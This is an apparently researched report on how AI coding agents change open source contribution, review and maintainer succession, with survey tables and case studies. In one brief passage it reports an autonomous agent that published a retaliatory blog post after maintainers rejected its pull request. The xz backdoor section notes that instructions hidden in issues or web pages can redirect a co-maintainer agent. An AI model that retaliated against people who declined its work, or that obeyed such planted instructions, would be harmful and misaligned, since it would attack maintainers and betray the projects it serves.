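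Curl did not restrict pull requests. Its author wrote that they had not been a problem, because nobody reviews one until it has passed all 200 automatic test runs. The limit therefore applied to the kind of contribution that curl could not test automatically. This may also explain why several scientific Python projects accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it but refuse AI-written bug reports, since somebody has to try to reproduce a bug to tell whether the report is true.

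ESLint ended a program more closely tied to recruitment, its contributor pool, which had paid outside contributors since 2022 for substantial work, including documentation and answers to users' questions. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) reports total payments of $51,180, including $24,680 in 2025. Most first-time contributors did not know about the payments, but the money brought some of them back, and a number eventually joined the team.

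The project decided that AI-generated work should not qualify, because its author had not spent much time learning how ESLint works. The maintainers first asked people to disclose AI use, but some did not, so they began checking submissions themselves. This became harder as models improved. Other users began to look for AI use too, commenting on pull requests, searching the monthly payment reports and sending private warnings. On 13 November 2026 the project closed the pool, because the team was tired of deciding who had written what and AI-generated pull requests had come to dominate. ESLint's AI policy still allows AI-generated pull requests, but only for issues that the team has marked as accepted.

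The case shows how hard it is to reward human effort when nobody can verify it. Other projects that have disclosure rules or reserve tasks for people also rely on distinguishing human work from AI work. A project could avoid this by rewarding things that take time, such as a year of answering users' questions, but then it would have less to offer first-time contributors.

According to daily.dev's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?*, Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, allows disclosed AI-written code but rejected a pull request from an autonomous agent, which then published a retaliatory blog post. Maintainers who decline a newcomer's patch risk losing a possible contributor, but when they decline an agent's patch, there may be no such person to lose. They now face another risk, since even a justified refusal can lead to a public attack that software can write with almost no effort.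 This is one incident, but it helps explain why barring unsupervised agents is among the most common measures in the policies.

### GitHub's caps and closed projects

In 2026 GitHub gave maintainers new ways to limit contributions. A post of 12 February described settings that restrict pull requests to collaborators (people with permission to change the project's code) or turn them off. On 17 June GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests a non-collaborator may have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt trusted people by adding them to a list. Since 29 June, projects have also been able to restrict issues to collaborators. In August GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their projects at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since 28 October, projects have been able to exempt people automatically if their account is old enough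 or they have had enough pull requests merged.

These settings differ in how they affect newcomers. A cap of two or three open pull requests hardly matters to somebody with one bug to fix, but it stops an account from sending fifty patches overnight. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, so using an agent doesn't get around the cap. A cap can still hold back a keen beginner if reviews are slow. With a cap of one, a newcomer whose first pull request waits two months can't submit another for review in the meantime. A collaborators-only setting shuts out every newcomer, however good the patch. Chiang is more concerned about the equivalent setting for issues, because that is where people who don't write code report problems.

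A few large projects have closed entirely to public pull requests. The web browser project Ladybird, which has more than 1,200 contributors, announced on 5 June 2026 that it would no longer accept them. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* gives the drawing tool tldraw and OpenAI's codex as other examples. Jazzband, an organisation that jointly maintained Python packages, shut down, and its announcement linked open membership to whether it could operate safely.

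Chiang doubts that such closures make projects safer. In two well-known attacks on open source software, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks closing a project reduces submissions, but the project still lacks reviewers and careful control over who can publish its code. If so, a closed project loses newcomers who could eventually have helped review code.

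### The defences maintainers prefer

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* also reports 11 defences collected from interviews with 11 maintainers. It then surveyed 229 people who work on open source about how likely their projects were to adopt each one.

| Defence | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automatic checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags without review | Low | 71% |
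| Make contributors show that they understand their patch | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before or instead of the code | High | 43% |
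| Require proof of identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Rotate sorting duties and invite the community to help review | High | 34% |

People preferred whatever took the least work. The researchers warn that filters that take little work protect reviewers' time now but may discourage the rough first attempts that good first issues were meant to attract. A project would notice the damage only years later, when it needed new maintainers. The red flags in the survey include missing approval and too many changed files, mistakes that honest beginners also make.

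The least popular defence is the only one that would add human reviewers. It would also let newcomers take part without writing code, since someone who reproduces bugs for a few months learns the project and meets its maintainers. Chiang also argues for this and wants projects to recognise such work as a contribution. Many respondents probably rejected this defence because they doubted that enough skilled volunteers would come forward. Just under half of respondents would use AI reviewers as a filter, so the group is still divided over AI co-maintainers.

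These answers describe intentions, and people who feel strongly about AI contributions were probably more likely to take part. Making contributors explain their patches, the third most popular defence, looks like the best compromise for newcomers. It takes little effort for someone who understands their change, and it starts the kind of conversation that helps maintainers get to know contributors. It will work less well if agents learn to write convincing explanations, which the researchers list as an open question.

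### Outside submissions and maintainers' own agents

Projects mostly attribute the new limits to submissions from outsiders. Those that imposed bans cite the burden of reviewing these submissions, and both curl and ESLint acted because of what outsiders sent. GitHub introduced its cap in response to complaints about low-quality patches from people with no ongoing involvement in the projects.

Recurring contributors opened about 497 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week in 2025, and one-time contributors opened only about 25. Pull requests to Kibana, a data dashboard tool developed by Elastic, rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the extra pull requests. GitHub's caps don't apply to maintainers or to employees with the right to change the code, so they can't slow growth from those contributors.

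Recurring contributors are not all maintainers, however. The group includes anyone who sent a second patch, including people who used agents to send many bad ones. If most of the growth had come from maintainers merging their own agents' work, the group's merge rate should have risen, because people seldom decline their own patches. Instead it fell by 3.5%. Either outsiders who send several AI-written patches account for a good part of the growth, or maintainers start more changes with agents than they finish. *On Autopilot?* also suggests a mixture of maintainers and outsiders, since about a third of the AI-assisted pull requests it studied came from people who already owned code in the project.

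The pressure has grown since those data ended. Garbutt (2026), in *Humanity in Open Source*, compares pull requests to five JavaScript projects in 2025 with those in the first half of 2026, doubling the 2026 counts to estimate a full year. They rose in all five projects, by between 6% and 185%. Garbutt, who maintains several such projects, mainly blames agents that act for strangers, but he admits that some of the volume comes from maintainers who release more than they otherwise would to keep up with competitors. Reviewing rose from 22% to 43% of his activity on GitHub, partly because he had taken on more projects.

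Maintainers' agents can also make it harder for newcomers to contribute, even when the agents open no pull requests. Garbutt, like Olson at Valkey, thinks he may as well use his own agent when a patch has no person behind it. Counts of pull requests don't show whether a patch was refused for this reason or an ordinary one.

On this evidence, AI submissions from outsiders account for nearly all of the written limits and closures, and probably for most of the fall in one-time contributors' merge rate since 2025. They explain less of the decline that began in 2023, before agents could submit pull requests in large numbers. Maintainers' own agents probably account for a substantial part of the growth in pull requests, possibly as much as outsiders do, and so for part of the queue newcomers wait in. Measuring each group's share more exactly would require separating pull requests by whether the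 author had write access to the code.

Some projects still attract many newcomers. Garbutt cites npmx, a young JavaScript project that received 1,412 pull requests from 224 people in its first 40 days. It merged 84% of them, and 205 of the 224 had at least one accepted. He says that humans wrote almost all of these contributions, though he doesn't explain how he knows. A new project has plenty of unfinished work and no backlog, so an established one might not get the same result by lifting its restrictions.

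## Case reports and activity logs of AI agents doing maintenance work

Projects that still accept patches from strangers need people to review those patches, and some now give part of the maintainers' work to agents. Most published accounts come from maintainers who chose to do this, and focus more on the maintainers' workload than on newcomers. Records of comments, commits and merges cover thousands of projects, but they don't show why people acted as they did.

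### Backports, releases and bug hunts at Valkey

The Valkey database project has mostly given its agents work that newcomers rarely did. Madelyn Olson told Techstrong TV that on the night before a release, she had the project's backporting agent copy the last batch of fixes into the release branch. The agent listed which fixes applied cleanly and which did not. She said the release was probably the most automated the project has done.

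Valkey's maintainers also use agents to look for bugs, and Olson says this works best when the task is narrow. They first worked with an agent on a test program that looks for crashes and memory errors. The search found a security flaw, which was still under embargo when she spoke. Her employer, AWS, pays for the computing and also sells a coding agent, so she isn't a neutral source.

She gives agents a more limited role in review. She told TFiR, a technology news outlet, that an agent summarises a pull request and picks out the main changes, and she then decides whether the change belongs in the project. She doesn't leave that decision to a model because models have a strong bias towards writing new code and often fit it badly into the existing code.

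Over about four months, the number of pull requests to Valkey rose by 30% and the number of lines changed in them rose by 500%, so the average pull request became about 4.6 times as long (6 ÷ 1.3). Summaries reduce the reading, but someone still has to check the code. Olson says the maintainers have become more used to refusing changes. She doesn't give an error rate for the backports or a count of newcomers. Agents that do backports probably have little direct effect on newcomers.

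### A revived plugin and the stranger who kept it alive

Agents can also bring back a maintainer who has drifted away. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes WP Document Revisions, a WordPress plugin that Balter began as a student in 2011. More than 2,000 sites use it, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet. Balter made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024. From January to 7 November 2026, the plugin had 756 commits, more than in any earlier year, and agents working for him made 478 of them.

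Balter says he carefully read every change the agents made. That comes to about eleven commits a week, which one person could plausibly read. He failed four times before he learned how to work with an agent. In his view, projects die when catching up takes more effort than ignoring them, and agents reduced the effort of catching up. This fits the optimists' argument that agents relieve maintainers of toil, and here that relief kept a maintainer who had nearly left.

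However, a person had kept the plugin going until then. In 2017 a stranger named Neil James reported a bug in its sidebar widget. He went on to work on features that became major releases, and has since made more than a thousand contributions. From 2019 to 2024 he made most of the commits in every year but one. Even so, the plugin once went 14 months without a release, and both releases in 2024 went out on the day a developer at the Ministry asked for one.

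James arrived while Balter was mostly absent, so there was plenty for him to do. If an agent had fixed the widget within the hour, James might have taken the fix and left, or the quick reply might have drawn him in sooner. One case isn't enough to tell which, but it does show that the agents don't provide a successor to Balter. James carried on without him, but the agents work on Balter's instructions, so their commits would stop if he lost interest again.

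James made 138 commits in 2026. Everyone else combined, including dependency bots, made 140, so the figures don't show whether any new people have joined since the project began using agents.

### The Linux kernel's AI reviewer

The agents at Valkey and WP Document Revisions report to a maintainer, but in the Linux kernel an agent's comments go to the people who send patches. Gushchin (2026) announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, his employer, pays for the computing.

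*The Sashiko patch-review system*, a notice by the Linux news site LWN, reports the main test of Sashiko, in which it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that later patches had fixed. Human reviewers had necessarily missed all 1,000, because a bug that a reviewer catches never enters the kernel and so can't be in the sample. The test shows that Sashiko catches bugs that people miss, but not whether it is a better reviewer than they are, and it doesn't count false alarms.

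Two days later the kernel's developers began to argue about how far to rely on Sashiko. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, proposed that patch authors be required to respond to its comments. Other maintainers objected, especially Lorenzo Stoakes. Stoakes was not hostile to the tool itself. In a friendly message that Gushchin answered the day after the announcement, Stoakes had said he would fix bugs that Sashiko had found in his own patches.

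Morton and Stoakes disagreed partly about what to count. Morton pointed out that about 60% of the reviews found a real bug. Stoakes replied that this was a rate per review, so the share of individual comments that were right was lower. A review with one correct comment out of three counts as a success, but the author still has to investigate two false alarms.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, uses phrase matching to sort 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by topic. It does not check whether the findings were correct.

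| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| Bugs that were there before the patch | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

The old bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where discussion of them made up 28% of the text on average. A contributor who submits a patch therefore has about a one in five chance of being told about a bug they did not cause.

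Suppose the programmer with the date bug sent her first patch to such a project and had to answer every comment. An experienced developer can dismiss a false alarm in one line, but she might need an evening to find out it was false. The findings about existing code could also teach her the most, since a newcomer is least likely to know how the rest of the system behaves. A maintainer could let her learn from them without having to answer them by moving the old bugs to a separate list, where some might make good first issues.

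Kernel reviewers also earn public credit by adding a "Reviewed-by" tag with their name to patches they vouch for. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer objected to an AI tool adding these tags, arguing that the tag states an opinion and a tool can't hold one. Another replied that no rule forbids it. Reviewers become known partly through these tags, so tags from a tool that comments on everything could make a newcomer's reviews harder to notice.

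### Renovate and replies in the maintainer's own words

Some maintainers use agents for code but not for conversation. Jamie Tanna leads Renovate, which keeps other projects' dependencies up to date. It has three core maintainers, none full-time. It had about 100 open pull requests when he took over and now has about 340, including 72 of his own. In *How much AI can a maintainer get away with using without losing their humanity?* (Tanna, 2026), he asks whether to let an agent answer contributors.

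Tanna is reluctant because agents have answered him in other projects, and he found it impersonal and a little disappointing. His general view is "if you couldn't be arsed to write that, why should I read it?" He has also seen users react to AI on oapi-codegen, another project he helps run, where his co-maintainer used Anthropic's Claude to clear much of a large backlog. Tanna was glad of it, but some users felt that "a bot" was doing the work. He doubts that labelling the messages as AI-written would make people feel better.

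Tanna also published rare figures on who contributes. They cover January to July of each year and leave out bot accounts. The number of people with more than 30 pull requests can be calculated from his totals.

| Pull requests opened | People in 2024 | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 251 |
| 2 to 5 | 56 | 86 |
| 6 to 30 | 8 | 12 |
| More than 30 | about 6 | about 6 |
| Total | about 237 | 355 |

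The share of people who opened more than one pull request hardly changed between 2024 (about 70 of 237, or 30%) and 2026 (104 of 355, or 29%), although the number of people grew by half. Tanna thinks agents explain most of that growth. If so, and if people who let agents write their first patch were much less likely to come back, as Cro suspects at Zig, the share should have fallen noticeably.

The figures are limited because they include both newcomers and established contributors, and anyone who arrived in July had little time to send a second patch. They also count pull requests opened, not merged, and with 340 waiting, many contributors have had no decision. The most active group, whose members are the closest to becoming maintainers, stayed at about six people.

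Over the same period, people started 37% fewer discussions on Renovate's forum than in 2024 and 46% fewer requests for help. Tanna thinks users now take such questions to AI models, which leaves the maintainers knowing less about common problems. The decline fits the assumption in Koren and colleagues' model that AI draws users away from a project's pages. But the number of people sending patches rose by half, so Renovate has so far lost people from the outer layer of the onion without losing contributors.

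### Fast merges with few comments

The logs suggest that people who work with agents get much less feedback than people who don't. *On Autopilot?* compared pull requests to the same popular projects over the same period in 2025. It counted a person as a code owner if, before agents arrived, they were the last to change at least one line in the project. The table covers only merged pull requests, and the percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

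| Who opened the pull request | Comments | Reviews | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-owner, no visible agent | 2.99 | 5.52 | 23% | 3.7 days |
| Non-owner, with an agent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 87% | 4 hours |
| Leading owner, no visible agent | 2.58 | 4.98 | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Leading owner, with an agent | 0.68 | 0.62 | 61% | 1 day |
| An agent's own account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2% | 2.4 days |

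Without agents, non-owners got more comments than leading owners (the people who had written most of the code), as one would expect if reviewers teach newcomers, but with agents they got fewer. Non-owners also had the highest merge rate of any group using agents, 84.8%, against 73.2% for leading owners. Without agents, non-owners had a lower merge rate than leading owners, 78.4% against 89.7%.

The study suggests that non-owners may use agents mostly for easy fixes, though it did not test this. Another explanation is that many non-owners are not newcomers. Merging a pull request requires permission to change the project's code, and a merge after four hours without discussion looks like an author merging their own work. The 1,797 people who used agents averaged about 13 closed pull requests each, which is a lot for newcomers. The study also did not link usernames belonging to the same person,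 so it will have counted some established developers as non-owners. The share of AI-assisted pull requests from non-owners, 67.5%, is therefore a poor estimate of the share from newcomers.

One person often handles an agent's pull request alone. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* sorted agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025 by who took part. In 78.9%, one person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. In 9.8%, one person reviewed it but committed no code. Two or more people took part in the remaining 11.3%. These are shares of pull requests, so they mostly reflect the few projects that use agents heavily.

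The 78.9% probably overstates how often people changed the agent's code. The study counted a commit as human unless it carried an agent's name, and Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex, one of the three agents included, hardly ever leaves its name in commits. Some of the commits counted as human will therefore be the agent's own. The logs show that a second person was seldom involved, so other contributors had fewer review discussions to read and join.

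### Who pays for review, and who repairs the result

In a survey of 239 reviewers by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The increase was moderate or significant according to 57.7%, and 25.9% described low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers as a major problem.

Some reviewers have responded by teaching less. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how their communication had changed, 54 described a move from mentoring to brisker, checklist-like replies. One called reviews of AI work "purely transactional". Another had stopped writing long educational comments on anything that looked like unedited AI output, but still helped newcomers who first showed that they understood the change. That is a reasonable way to ration effort, but a beginner whose own patch looks machine-made must now show that she understands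 it before she gets any teaching.

The same reviewers said they were more cautious about AI-written changes than the logs suggest. If a change reorganised code without altering what it does and passed all the tests, 52.3% said they were likely to accept it without further explanation when a person wrote it, and 19.7% when an AI did. The gap is probably overstated, because the question about the human version always came first. Still, reviewers with these views seem unlikely to approve most agent-assisted patches from strangers without question, which is another reason to think that many of the silent merges were authors approving their own work.

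Whoever wrote the code usually repairs it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The same agent opened 69.6% of these fixes and a person opened 27.4%. People opened 38.4% of the fixes to Codex's work but only 5.0% of those to Copilot's. When people's pull requests needed fixing, people opened 89.1% of the fixes.

The records don't show who noticed the fault or told the agent to fix it, so maintainers may do more of this work than the figures suggest. The pattern also affects counts of newcomers. Earlier research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that developers fix about half of their own bugs, mainly because they feel responsible for them. But a contributor whose agent sends the repair will be recorded as having returned, even if she never looked at what went wrong.

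### What happens to AI review comments

An AI reviewer can answer a newcomer immediately, but code authors ignore most of its advice. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code, from 300 projects that use AI reviewers. They checked whether the merged code was closer to what the reviewer had suggested.

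| | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Specific code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Adopted (calculated) | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Not adopted (calculated) | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

AI and human reviewers contributed about the same number of accepted suggestions, but authors had to deal with more than six times as many rejected suggestions from AI as from human reviewers. Adoption may also depend on who makes the suggestion, since an author who wants a maintainer to merge her patch has a strong reason to follow his suggestions but can often ignore a tool's.

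*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found a higher rate, with developers accepting 36.4% of about 31,000 comments by CodeRabbit. Some difference is to be expected, because that study used a language model to classify what developers said in response to each comment, whereas Zhong and colleagues required the change to survive in the merged code. Both figures are well below the human rate.

Less experienced contributors seem to follow AI review comments more often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of AI review tools on GitHub, found that many comments went unaddressed, but that concise and specific ones were addressed more often, particularly by less experienced contributors. Beginners may have more to learn from the comments. They may also be less able to recognize a bad suggestion, or less willing to disregard it. If most of the suggestions that experienced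 authors reject are wrong or pointless, a newcomer who follows them all will waste time and may make her patch worse.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* quotes an exchange in which a contributor went back and forth with Copilot's reviewer for a long time while the pull request kept growing. The maintainer then asked what the plan was, said the pull request seemed to attempt everything at once, and advised splitting it into several smaller ones. Copilot's reviewer had no role in the merge decision and no information about what the project wanted. A short human comment about scope at the start would have saved most of the work.

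The same study found that Copilot's review helps more with small changes. An average-sized pull request with a Copilot review was 15.7% more likely to be merged at any given moment than a comparable one without. Each doubling of the added lines reduced that advantage by about 2%. Most first patches are small, so newcomers could benefit, at least from faster merging.

### Learning and being noticed

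Human reviewers also comment differently from AI reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' opening comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions about the change, such as why it removed something, and 4% to 6% contained knowledge about the project. Code suggestions that came with such knowledge had the highest adoption rate, 75.8%.

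Questions let a newcomer show what she understands. If a maintainer asks why she changed the date function and she answers well, the maintainer learns something about her that he or she can no longer learn from the patch alone. AI reviewers usually state the fault and supply the correction in one comment, which leaves her little to explain. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations they started ended after that first comment. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of the conversations went further.

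Agents receive much of the attention that people still give. Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more comments per conversation when people reviewed agent-written code than when they reviewed other people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports earlier research in which people's comments on agents' pull requests more often steered the agent than evaluated the code. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer spent 16 turns with an agent that had offered to open a pull request and then could not do it. A reviewer who spends that long with a beginner may gain a colleague, but one who spends it with an agent can gain at most the patch and perhaps better instructions for next time.

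Much review is tedious, and a contributor who only wants her bug fixed may be happy with a merge that comes without discussion. The few who might have stayed with the project are worse off, because nobody has taught them anything and the maintainers know no more about them than before.

### The missing retention study

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether newcomers come back more or less often after a project introduces AI triage or review. The study of Copilot's reviewer comes closest, but it doesn't separate newcomers from regulars. Xu, Cui and colleagues found no change in retention after projects adopted coding agents, but those agents may not respond to newcomers at all.

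The case reports could fill part of the gap. Tanna had Claude compile his figures from records he already kept, which suggests that other maintainers could produce the same table with little effort. For a project with an AI co-maintainer, a useful table would give the share of first-time contributors who sent another patch within six months, for the periods before and after the project adopted the agent.

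## What happens to projects that lose their contributors

A shrinking contributor base does lasting harm only if projects need the people they lose. Researchers have studied this by following projects whose main developers left and by recording which packages in large collections become inactive. Most of their data predate coding agents, so the findings show how much projects depended on people when only people could do the work.

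### The truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project got into serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it from projects' histories. The algorithm identifies each file's main authors by who created the file and how many changes each person made. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files.

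Suppose a library has 100 files. Ana is the main author of 45, Ben of 25, Chloe of 20 and Dev of 10. Ana's files are less than half the total, but she and Ben together account for 70, so the truck factor is 2. If Ana's agent then rewrites ten of Ben's files in commits under her name, she becomes the main author of 55 files and the truck factor drops to 1, although Ben may still know those ten files better than she does. The truck factor uses authorship as a proxy for knowledge, and the experiments on learning suggest that authorship is a weaker proxy when an agent wrote the code.

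Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects in the study, 57% had a truck factor of 1, 25% had a truck factor of 2, and fewer than 6% had one above 5. Most of them therefore depended on one or two people years before AI agents arrived. OpenSSL, the encryption library used by two thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious bug affected millions of sites.

Quantum computing projects seem to have even fewer contributors. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 81.7% of public quantum repositories depended on a single contributor. That survey alone can't show that the problem predates coding agents, but *Software Engineering for Quantum Programming* (2022) had already found that most repositories in which people were trying out quantum programming had only one contributor. Many of those repositories were never meant to become working software, so a good part of the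 81.7% may be personal experiments that don't need a new maintainer.

### When the core leaves

Avelino and colleagues then looked for projects that had lost every developer in the truck-factor group. They counted a project as recovered if someone new later joined that group. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger and less select set of projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
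|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 of the most popular | 36,464 with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors |
| Lost the whole core at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Recovered, of those that lost it | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries that relied on one new core developer | 86% | 96% |
| Lost the core and found no successor, of all projects (calculated) | 10% | 65% |

Popularity explains some of the gap, but the definitions probably matter as much. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit. Taken literally, this rule misses a lone developer who quits and isn't replaced, because their last commit is also the project's last. The study also left out projects that described themselves as unmaintained. Both choices undercount projects that died completely, so the 16% is probably too low and the 41% too high.

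Nourry and colleagues counted anyone with no commits for a year as having left, which catches those projects but also includes people on a long break. Avelino and colleagues tested a one-year cutoff and found that 18% of core developers had at some point paused for longer than that and come back. The true loss rate for ordinary projects is therefore likely to be below 90%. Both studies still found that most projects that lose their core developers don't find a successor.

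In 52% of the recoveries that Avelino and colleagues found, all the new core developers had contributed to the project before the old core left. In 41% they had all arrived afterwards, and in 7% the new core included both. Existing contributors thus had a part in 59% of recoveries, which is the most direct evidence that a project's outer layers of contributors act as a reserve. Of the new core developers, 64% appeared within a year.

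Thirty-three of these successors answered a survey. Of these, 53% said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and 13% were paid to contribute. The help they mentioned most often was having friendly, active owners (41%). The most common barrier was lack of time (26%), followed by lack of access to the main repository (19%), sometimes because the maintainers who could have granted it had disappeared. The survey reached only people who succeeded, so it probably understates the barriers.

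The number of contributors alone seems to be a poor guide to whether anyone will take over a project. Avelino and colleagues found that projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers, while those that did not had a median of 47. If each past contributor independently had a 2% chance of taking over, a project with 32 of them would find a successor 48% of the time, and one with 47 would do so 61% of the time. Nourry and colleagues, however, found more contributors in the projects that recovered.

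### Which packages go quiet

Survival studies follow whole collections of packages to find what distinguishes the ones that last. Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb (2018), in *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects*, tracked 46,547 packages in PyPI, the main collection of Python software. They called a package dormant if it averaged less than one commit a month in the year before its latest commit.

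Packages with more contributors were much less likely to go dormant, which is partly true by definition, since nobody can contribute code without making commits. But among packages with equal numbers of contributors, those with more commits were more likely to go dormant. Maintainers told the researchers that mature projects often combine many small changes into one commit, which may explain this result. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that extra output from the same few people keeps a project alive. Six of the ten maintainers interviewed agreed without reservation that more contributors make a project more sustainable, most often because they provide a larger pool from which to recruit core contributors.

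*The Walking Packages*, by Freitas, Phifer and Fronchetti, suggests a steeper effect among packages for ROS 2, a widely used toolkit for programming robots. Of the 810 repositories studied, 40.4% of those with up to three contributors were still active after five years, compared with 82.7% of those with four to 18 and 99.5% of those with more. These figures exaggerate the benefit of having many contributors, because a project that lasts longer has more time to collect them.

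The monthly number of newcomers is a fairer measure, and it also predicted survival. A project one standard deviation above the average had about 69% less risk of going inactive, though the confidence interval runs from 7% to 90%. Projects that labeled newcomer-friendly tasks had five times the risk. Freitas and colleagues suspect that projects add these labels once they are in decline, in which case the labels would not be causing it.

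Popular packages lose their maintainers too. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 widely used JavaScript packages and found that maintainers had abandoned 15% of them between 2015 and 2020. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the rest. About 78,000 active GitHub projects depended directly on one of the abandoned packages when its maintainers stopped. Only 18% of the sampled projects removed the package, after 13.5 months on average. Projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package at any given time if its maintainers had publicly announced that they were stopping.

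Some packages go quiet because they are finished. *showing our work* (2026) lists Python packages, such as six and colorama, that score zero on a common test of recent maintenance for this reason. Between 90,000 and 200,000 other packages rely on each of them, directly or indirectly. Avelino and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, since even complete software needs bug fixes. They checked the descriptions of the 187 projects that had not recovered and found only one that was described as feature-complete, and its maintainers still fixed bugs.

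AI co-maintainers will make it harder to tell when people have stopped maintaining a project. The test used by Miller and colleagues was two years without any activity, and the one used by Freitas and colleagues was about six months. If an agent kept updating dependencies and answering issues, neither test would detect that the last person had left. Freitas and colleagues do identify "zombie" months, in which a project shows activity but no human commits, but they distinguish humans from bots by the type of GitHub account, so an agent working through a maintainer's own account would count as human. Users would then lose the warning that helps them move to something else, unless the project published the date a person last made a decision.

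### The xz backdoor

xz is a small compression library that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008, and he was still maintaining it in 2022 as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share control with an attacker.

In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to XZ Utils, and more useful ones followed. The next spring, two other accounts, probably fake, began complaining on the mailing list about slow progress and calling for a new maintainer. Lasse Collin, the maintainer, replied that he had not lost interest, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. By the end of June 2022 he was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. Tan was merging code directly by December and published a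 first release the following March.

In February 2024 Tan hid malicious code in binary files that looked like test data. The release archive also contained a modified build script, absent from the public repository, that put the code into the finished library. On some Linux systems the code let the attacker run commands without logging in. Freund disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems, already included it.

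A similar handover happened in 2018, when the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, unknowingly gave it to an attacker who added code to steal cryptocurrency, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024). Tan was more patient with xz, and for over two years did what maintainers hope a newcomer will do. Collin had nobody to compare Tan with and, as far as the timeline shows, no other regular contributor who could review Tan's work.

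### What an agent would have changed at xz

An AI co-maintainer would have relieved the pressure that the attacker exploited. Collin wrote that his resources were too limited and that many emails were waiting for replies. An agent could have drafted those replies and reviewed the patches, so the complaints would have been less convincing and Collin would have needed Tan less. He might also have had more energy for the project. But the complainers could have found something else to object to, such as having to deal with a bot.

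It is less certain that an agent would have caught the malicious code. A simple script can compare a release archive with the repository, and a capable model might have flagged the different build script in the archive. The test files were harder to suspect. The project's documentation had long stated that many of them were handmade and had no other source, so an agent that read it would have had a ready explanation for their strange contents.

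The larger problem is that Tan was a maintainer and could have changed the agent's instructions. Tan had already done something similar with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open source programs automatically. In March 2023 Tan arranged to receive its bug reports, and in July switched off its testing of a feature that the attack later relied on, although the timeline notes that this may have been innocent. An AI reviewer would have helped against Tan only if somebody else had controlled it.

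Agents also give attackers new ways to compromise a project. Li and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in issues or web pages can redirect an agent, so an attacker might target the co-maintainer instead of winning the human maintainer's trust. An attacker can also use agents to produce years of competent small patches and to pose as a few impatient users who praise them. A long record of reliable work would then be weaker evidence of good faith.

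### How many people a project needs

Optimists can draw a good argument from the recovery studies. One new core developer was enough in most recoveries, and agents let one person do more, as Balter's revived WordPress plugin shows. If agents supply most of the labour, a project may not need dozens of code contributors.

Contributors supplied more than labour, however. Somebody has to decide what the software should do and which requests to refuse. One person can do this, but they need to know what users want. Most of the successors in the survey by Avelino and colleagues learned this by using the software. An AI agent learns it from what people write to the project or from what the maintainer says, and projects such as Renovate now hear less from users. A project therefore needs contact with many users, though most of them don't need to send code.

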